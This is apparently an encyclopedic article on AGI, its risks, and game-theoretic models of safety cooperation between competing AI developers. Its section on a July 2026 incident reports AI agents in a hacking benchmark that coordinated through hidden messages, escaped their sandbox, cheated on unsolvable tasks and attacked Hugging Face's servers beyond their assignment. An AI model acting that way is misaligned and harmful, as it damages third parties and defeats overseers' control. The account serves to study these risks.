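# International talks on artificial general intelligence and safety cooperation between competing developers

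## Artificial general intelligence, its expected benefits and risks, and the forms cooperation can take

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A handful of American companies and several Chinese ones are competing to build such systems, and both countries' governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Many leaders of this work warn that the competition makes the resulting systems less safe. A safe system behaves as its developers intend, resists misuse and stays under human control. These leaders and others have therefore proposed ways for rivals to cooperate, ranging from conversation to binding limits on the pace of development.

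### Definitions of AGI and superintelligence

Researchers and companies use the term AGI in several senses. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a long-tested model of human mental abilities, to divide intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts human tests for each. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, which is a large improvement but still far from AGI. The models did well on knowledge but very badly at storing long-term memories.

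Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, does not set a single threshold for AGI. Its 2023 Levels of AGI framework treats intelligence as continuous and rates systems by both capability and generality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match and a procedure for testing systems against them.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei describes the technology as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He thinks this is likely if models keep improving with added computing power for another year or two. He imagines a hundred million such minds working at once, which a test of one system against one educated adult would not capture.

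These differences would matter a good deal to anyone drafting an agreement. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who heads the chip designer Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Results on a single test can also vary with the software used to run the system. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a strong claim of AGI fails under the educated-adult standard, at least for the systems tested in 2025, because a system must match an educated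 adult across the whole range of abilities.

A pact that took effect "at AGI" would leave its parties free to dispute whether it had taken effect. Recent proposals rely on measurable quantities. Amodei would require outside testing of models above a computing-power threshold. OpenAI prefers thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, according to *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), The Free Press Journal's report on an essay the company published on 30 November.

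In US federal documents from late 2026, "super intelligence" may also simply mean AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order binds only the executive branch and does not change the legal definition of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*.

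### Expected benefits

The boldest claims concern medicine. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. In his June essay, he writes that AI would make these cures possible by producing more candidate drugs, with larger effects and fewer side effects, including some for diseases that nobody can treat today. Larger effects allow smaller and cheaper trials. But he also writes there that American or European drug approval usually takes seven to eight years, which would use up most of the period he allows. He therefore wants regulators to reform their procedures first.

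According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early December 2026 that his company's next models would help people "discover new science". He also said that start-ups already do in a weekend what once felt like years of work.

These forecasts come from people who sell the product, so they should be discounted somewhat. They still shape the argument about cooperation, because anyone who believes them will see every month of delay as a month without the benefits. Amodei also warns that if AI can do most mental work better than people, the economy may grow very fast while many workers permanently lose their place in it.

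### The main risks

Misuse is the most immediate danger. Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, as proof that the best models can threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, and he expects a comparable danger from biological weapons soon.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not choose and they cannot stop it. OpenAI adds in its November essay that even a perfectly well-behaved system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

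Another worry is that AI could concentrate power. In September 2026, Altman named this and loss of control as two ways progress could go very badly. Amodei imagines a government whose automated army obeys unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. He thinks companies could become dangerous in the same way, as the East India Company did. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that no company or oligopoly should control the economy.

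This last risk is an argument against some forms of cooperation, including safety agreements among a few firms. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected to Amodei's proposals in November 2026, arguing that rules for the largest laboratories would let them write those rules and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly news item on Amodei's second pacing essay, reports the objection.

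### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI and Amodei both cite the same event as a reason to slow down when safety work falls behind. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Each agent, or running copy of a model, worked in a sandbox, a sealed virtual computer that was supposed to keep it from reaching the internet or the other agents.

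OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents escaped a sealed environment. They left messages for one another in a shared internal service, used security flaws to reach the internet, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to do this. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.

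Much of the trouble began with tasks that had no solution. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among these. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat. Some continued the attack after noting in their own reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment. In their reports, OpenAI stresses the search for ready-made solutions, while METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The effort gained them nothing, because many already had the data they needed, and they were trying to satisfy a further check that OpenAI had never built in.

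OpenAI was slow to see what was happening. One of its teams noticed agents passing messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July were not made aware of the significance. They repaired the shared service and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its investigators made the connection the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

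METR's figures deserve some caution. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered only part of the affair, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though METR stated that every important deletion was mentioned.

The incident did little direct harm. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and Amodei agrees that the economic damage was minimal. He worries, though he offers no calculation, that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also argues that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because milder ones had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. OpenAI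 called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

### Recursive self-improvement

Amodei's other reason for slowing down is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. AI systems already write code for the companies that train them. If a new model does that work better, the next model arrives sooner and does it better again, a cycle called recursive self-improvement. In the full form of this cycle, a model would build its successor with no human involvement, which Amodei calls "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He wrote in November 2026 that current models could not yet do this but might in the near future.

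A partial form of the cycle in which AI helps build better AI already exists. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was seeing early signs of the cycle. The share of code is a loose measure of how much AI contributes, since people may still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. Amodei nevertheless believes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of this cycle, and that the process could outpace researchers' ability to understand and control what they build. It could also turn a small lead into a large one if the leading company's own models are the best AI researchers.

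### The frontier developers and the gaps between them

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. For the United States, a reasonable list is the corporate signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety commitment of 29 September 2026. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nvidia belongs on the list mainly because it supplies the chips the others train on. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

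According to Freedom Bunker's account of the November essay, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A short delay can therefore erase much of a developer's lead. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and it would halve a three-month lead over a rival. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

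The estimate for China is uncertain, and Anthropic has a stake in how people read it because the company campaigns for strict controls on chip exports. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that democracies held a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories "are not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

Open-weight models complicate the count further. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall them afterwards. OpenAI warned in August 2026 that many outside models, including open-source ones, would "soon" match the capabilities of its own models in the July incident, but it gave no timeframe. An agreement among only the leading American companies could therefore slow the development of the most advanced systems for a while, but developers outside the agreement would eventually reach the same capabilities.

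### Five forms of cooperation

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, argues that rivals can cooperate on safety while still competing for customers. In the paper's sense, developers cooperate when they take appropriate precautions, which they are more likely to do if they trust their competitors to do the same. Older industries offer precedents. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for a private body that evaluates plants and shares its findings among their operators. How far the argument applies to AI depends on what the parties promise.

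The least demanding form of cooperation is talking, in which companies or governments tell one another what they fear and what they have seen, without having to change their plans. One example is the incident hotline that the White House moved to establish with China in September 2026, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Talking is useful even without an agreement, because a company that knows its rivals share its worries has some reason to expect them to act on those worries.

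Sharing safety knowledge is a slightly more demanding form of cooperation. A developer that learns how to detect or prevent bad behaviour in its models passes the method on so that others can adopt it. Amodei counts on this as part of what he calls a race to the top, in which one company's good practice leads its rivals to follow. Sharing is difficult because the same files often contain both safety findings and trade secrets. After the July incident, OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand full transcripts, but for intellectual property reasons it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the published report.

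Common standards commit each party to certain practices and, usually, to letting someone check them. Under the White House accord, each company is to maintain controls on its models, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside auditor and report to a committee of its board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord carries no penalties. Such standards take money and time, but a company that meets them can build what it likes. They also address OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable rules.

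Agreed limits on development go further because they affect what the companies compete over. In its November essay, OpenAI proposes limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and having developers prove their safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies under a common limit could still compete on price, reliability and service, but a more capable model is much of what they sell, so safety becomes harder to separate from competition. Amodei insists that his version would not halt training or technical progress. He concedes that some of the necessary coordination is legally difficult without government support, and that the parties would need a way to check on one another.

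Rivals might build a system jointly or promise in advance to divide what it earns. Either arrangement would require the likely winner to give up some of the gains. Amodei's June essay describes a partial version, in which democracies share chips and the economic benefits of AI among themselves while denying chips to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. A developer with a guaranteed share has less to lose by coming second, and so less reason to cut corners. President Trump took the opposite view of the stakes on the day he signed the accord, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and doubting that there would be a second place. A government with that view can still keep a hotline open with its rival, but it will be much harder to persuade to share the gains.

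## Why competition can lead developers to spend too little on safety

Safety work uses researchers, computing power and time that a developer could otherwise spend on a more capable model. A company without rivals would still do this work as long as the benefit to the company justified the resources. Close rivals make the work harder to justify, because one of them may take the lead during a month of testing. If every company responds by testing less, they finish in much the same order but with more dangerous products. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, calls this a collective action problem, in which all the companies would gain if all of them took care, but each expects to do better by cutting back.

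Researchers have turned this argument into mathematical models. The models help show what the argument depends on, but none gives a trustworthy probability of disaster. Some later models overturn results of earlier ones.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the winner switches on its AI.

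A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the capability of every other, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader would like to be completely safe, but each precaution lowers its score and makes it easier to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must choose a safety level just below s − D. Winning in this way is therefore worth about s − D to it. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s. The leader keeps its place as long as overtaking is worth no more than standing back:

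s − D ≤ (1 − e)s

This simplifies to es ≤ D, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

s = D/e

or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without the intermediate steps. The leader has no reason to choose less safety than this, since it wins anyway and would only add to its own risk.

If the leading team is ahead by 0.2, a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution, e determines how safe it can be without giving the second team a reason to overtake. When e = 1, the leader's maximum safety level is 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. When e = 0.5, the maximum is 0.4, and the risk is 60%. When e = 0.2, the leader can be completely safe, and the risk is zero. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7 when e = 0.5, the second team could overtake with a level just under 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.35 it would get by standing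 back. If the leader chose 0.4, overtaking and standing back would both be worth 0.2 to the second team, so it would gain nothing by overtaking.

Only the teams' attitude to losing differs between the three cases; their skills and technology are the same. This is the simplest argument for sharing the gains, which would lower e. The formula also gives a higher risk for closer races. If e = 1 and the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the risk rises from 80% to 90%.

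### The number of teams and what they know about one another

To find the average risk, the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, and the race is safer. The result also depends on how many teams there are and on what they know. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
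|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this happens because the top two teams in a larger field tend to be closer together. Extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others than against one.

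Information also increases the risk in this example, because a team can tell whether cutting corners would change the result only if it knows where it stands, such as when a rival is just behind. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but either of the other two cases can be the riskier one. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

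This would be awkward for anyone who wants developers to tell one another more. However, the model assumes that the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption and let luck play a part. Their players are two states developing a dangerous military technology, but the structure is otherwise the same. If one state's score is higher than the other's by k, its chance of winning is

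1 / (1 + exp(−mk))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a gap of 0.1, the better-placed state wins 52% of the time if m = 1 and 99% of the time if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches D/e, as in the older model.

Cutting corners on safety gains little when the outcome depends mostly on luck. When information is public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close together cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harmful effect is larger only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck matters little. In the case they plot, public information becomes the more dangerous condition once m, the measure of decisiveness, passes 6.

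It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. The paper suggests that decisiveness is high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and developers are confident about how to make progress. By that test, AI development in 2026 looks fairly decisive, since leading developers expect more computing power to keep improving their models. That would put AI nearer the end of the scale where openness about capabilities is harmful.

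Secrecy has its own dangers, though, as in the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production without showing proof. The United States believed it was behind and built rapidly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. This example is more about the speed of an arms build-up than the safety of a technology, so it only loosely supports the idea that competition leads developers to spend too little on safety.

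The older model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but several developers already run powerful models at the same time. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, both sides take fewer of them, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the protection. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither side knows its capability, the chosen safety level can fall by half.

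A larger lead may not always reduce the risk either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states use a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version as finding that a larger lead lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

### Cooperation as a choice between two companies

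Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would make a company take care when it is unsure whether its rival will. Cooperating again means taking appropriate precautions, and a company that fails to do so defects. One company's payoffs are:

| | The other company cooperates | The other company defects |
|---|---|---|
| This company cooperates | a | b |
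| This company defects | c | d |

Let p be the probability that this company gives to the other one cooperating. Cooperation pays when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Suppose that a = 8, b = 0 and d = 3. Both companies then prefer mutual care (8) to mutual carelessness (3), and a company that takes care alone gets nothing. The outcome then depends on c, the reward for exploiting a careful rival. If c = 10, the condition becomes 8p > 10p + 3(1 − p), which is true only if p is greater than 3. A probability can't exceed 1, so the company is careless even if it trusts its rival completely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

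If c = 6, the condition becomes 8p > 6p + 3(1 − p), and cooperating is the better choice when p is above 0.6. The company now does best by matching the other's choice, a situation known as a stag hunt, and trust can solve the problem. If b also rises from 0 to 2, so that cooperating alone is less harmful, p only has to be above one third.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from the inequality. The table starts from the case where c = 6 and the company needs p above 0.6.

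| Factor | What it means | Example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that the other will cooperate | p rises | above 0.6 |
| Shared upside | Mutual care is worth more | a rises from 8 to 12 | above 1/3 |
| Low exposure | Taking care alone costs less | b rises from 0 to 2 | above 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a careful rival gains less | c falls from 6 to 2 | above 1/3 |
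| Shared downside | Mutual carelessness is worse | d falls from 3 to 1 | above 1/3 |

(A footnote in the paper reverses the directions for b and c, but the inequality and the descriptions of the factors agree with the table.)

Changing payoff b or d by two points has the same effect as changing a or c by four. At a trust level of one third, the company thinks its rival is twice as likely to defect as to cooperate, so the payoffs if the rival defects count twice as much. When trust is low, protecting careful companies from loss may therefore be more effective than increasing the rewards for both companies being careful.

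The factors also affect one another. If a company shows its rival evidence that it will take care, the rival has more reason to do the same, which justifies more trust. Distrust can build up in the same way, so Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiving an apparent lapse. A close race makes cooperation harder, because a small advantage from defecting may decide the winner and each company knows that the other is tempted to defect. The paper proposes four strategies for improving these conditions, including joint research and more outside oversight.

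### Why customers, courts and regulators may not correct the problem

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not usually abandon safety tests to compete. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because customers, liability law and regulation make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI.

Customers can punish an unsafe product only if they can recognise one. Few buyers can judge a complex AI model, and even its developer may struggle to predict its failures. Waiting to see which products cause harm is a poor method if the first serious failure is catastrophic. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites recommendation algorithms and addictive content, which spread widely despite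 healthy competition between the companies offering them. The example is reasonable, though people disagree about how much harm these products do.

Liability law makes companies pay for the harm they cause, including harm to strangers. It works less well when the damage is spread thinly over many people or has many causes, such as a general loss of trust in online information. It also fails for very large disasters, because a company can lose no more than it has. A developer with assets of $100 billion has the same financial exposure to a disaster costing $1 trillion as to one costing $10 trillion. Insurance does not remove this limit, because the loss may be too large for an insurer as well.

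Regulators could require precautions in advance, but they would need to understand the technology in detail. If they misjudge a system's risk, their rules may be too strict or too lax. Companies can move to countries with looser rules, and some failures, such as the sudden market crashes that automated trading has caused, happen faster than officials can respond. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019, when little regulation was aimed specifically at AI, so this part of their case is the most out of date.

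All three pressures would weaken further if one company suddenly pulled far ahead. It might then gain more from using its system to undermine competitors than from pleasing customers, and the courts might act too late to matter. Still, competition is not bad in general. A price war is also a collective action problem for the companies, but it benefits their customers.

### Whether being first pays, and whether the race has an end

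Both models assume that being first is an advantage. A leader can protect its methods by patents or secrecy, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before others do. But latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers may often do better, and say their paper analyses the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is at least moderately valuable.

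The small gaps between American frontier developers in 2026 suggest that followers catch up quickly and that a lead is worth less than the companies think. But a lead would be worth more if the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement pulled steadily away from the others. Much of the case for a dangerous race therefore depends on how strong recursive self-improvement turns out to be.

*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that the race ends when one team builds its AI. Real development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Companies in such a race would still want to hurry, especially if they were close together, but no single decision to cut corners would decide the outcome. Askell and colleagues add that perpetual races tend to produce one entrenched leader, which then has less reason to trade safety for speed.

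Their analysis also simplifies by assuming that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this but use it as a kind of worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way may help to make it true.

### Repeated play

A company that cuts corners on safety may gain a lead, but its rivals can retaliate later. If companies expect retaliation for defecting and continued cooperation for taking care, they have more reason to take care. A game that resembles a prisoner's dilemma when played once can therefore become more like a stag hunt when played many times. Askell and colleagues conclude that one-round examples are probably too pessimistic, except when progress is very rapid, which might leave time for only one round.

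In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when retaliation is enough. In their model, two companies choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more capable company's capabilities are at or below the level of safety knowledge. Above that level, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits.

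The companies can race at full speed for ever, or they can pace themselves. When they pace, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety knowledge lets its rival catch up, and both then advance no faster than safety knowledge does. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is (the effective hazard), on how quickly a company's profits grow with its own capability (α), and on how quickly they shrink with its rival's (β):

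- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can sustain itself and endless racing cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, where both companies would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down against a rival that never does would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it raced. That gain of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race.

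Discussion between companies could plausibly do the most good in the middle range, because the result there depends on what each company expects of the other. Talking would achieve much less if the companies believed the hazard was low. They might well believe this when the public should not, since the companies in this model count only their own lost profits. Faster progress in safety also favours pacing, because companies then give up less growth by waiting.

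### Unclear and hidden defection

A company can retaliate only if it knows that its rival has defected. But companies can be more or less careful, and one may fall short without meaning to because it failed to foresee what a small safety budget would lead to. Askell and colleagues note that their division between cooperating and defecting leaves this out. If an agreement does not say exactly what counts as a breach, the other party may have no clear breach to respond to.

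Developers also use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company learns of its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, L. A company that secretly races during that delay gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the other can react, and it keeps that lead even if the other then races too. In much of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

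In *Racing to the Precipice*, information makes a race more dangerous because the teams make one irrevocable choice, and knowing that a rival is close gives them a reason to take more risk. Companies that interact repeatedly can instead use information about each other's behaviour to reward care and punish carelessness. An agreement might therefore do better to reveal whether each party is keeping its promises than to publish a detailed ranking of their capabilities.

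Even knowing how competitors behave does not always help. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models two companies that advance until they stop permanently. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each company prefers to stop if and only if the other does.

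If both companies are rational, know this about each other and can see at once when the other stops, they stop at or before a definite point. If news of a stop travels very slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Trust matters as well, because either company may suspect that the other is a reckless type that will never stop:

- With low trust, they always race until disaster.
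- With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both possible.
- With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race for ever.

At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse. If each company will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, both can wait for confirmation instead of stopping at once. Detection must become even faster before it makes sense again for both to stop immediately. At least in this model, partial transparency could therefore be worse than very little or a great deal.

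### How much of the haste comes from rivalry

Companies may hurry for reasons other than rivalry, such as impatience for profits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much the contest itself adds to the hurry. He separates this from a second effect of having several developers, where each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In his model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%.

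The contest for the prize accounts for more than 90% of this difference in risk if Gan removes it before the other effect, and 65% if he averages over both possible orders. These shares fall to 69% and 44% when racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe.

These percentages deserve less weight than their precision suggests. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into making models more capable, and he sets the strength of the rivalry to produce that split. At the resulting speed, impatience and the shared danger explain less than a tenth of the risk that a laboratory accepts to save one more month, so rivalry has to account for the rest. The large role of rivalry therefore comes partly from the assumptions. Gan describes the figures as a scenario, not as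 estimates.

Gan finds that each laboratory races harder as more of them enter, provided that the industry's total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. Gan also cites a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and others, who find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

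In his model, the White House accord does not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed, so going faster remains just as profitable. Even if every laboratory had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. Publishing every capability finding immediately would help much more, because nobody could then get ahead. In reality, companies publish late and hold some findings back, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

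Most of these recent models are better at explaining why companies hurry than why they spend too little on safety. Gan fixes the amount of safety work in his main analysis, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the companies do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two identical players such as the United States and China, also takes the rate of safety learning as given, which it lists as a limitation. The older model by Armstrong and colleagues is cruder, but it lets teams choose how careful to be.

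### An experiment with human players

People may not behave as any of these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

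The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants, and the clearest was that people responded to their opponent. In the fullest analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds that a participant would make an unsafe move in the next round by about 1.8.

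The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both players had just played safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment also left out the shared danger central to the theoretical models, since an unsafe player risked only a personal setback.

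## What has been observed of competition and safety decisions

A company that cuts precautions to keep up with a rival has little reason to say so, which makes the theory hard to test against real decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI are partial exceptions, because their safety policies describe how rivals' conduct could change their own requirements. Yet both companies slowed some of their work in 2026 without a binding agreement that anyone else would do the same.

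### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, pairing levels of model capability with safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or release potentially catastrophic models "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable.

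Anthropic withdrew this unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, citing a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry recommendations.

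Anthropic plainly admitted that competition had weakened a safety commitment, but it was responding to what it expected its rivals to do. It wrote that the situation it described "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. In Askell and colleagues' terms, Anthropic put a low probability on its rivals cooperating and changed its own strategy in advance.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than rivalry in its announcement of the new version. It wrote that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company also blamed slow government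 action, and pointed out that meeting the strictest security standard in a report by RAND, a research institute, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Critics gave these other reasons less weight. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. The Wall Street Journal's explanation was competitive pressure, which he considers oversimplified but not wrong.

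Anthropic kept some promises that depend on its competitors. These promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
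| There is strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

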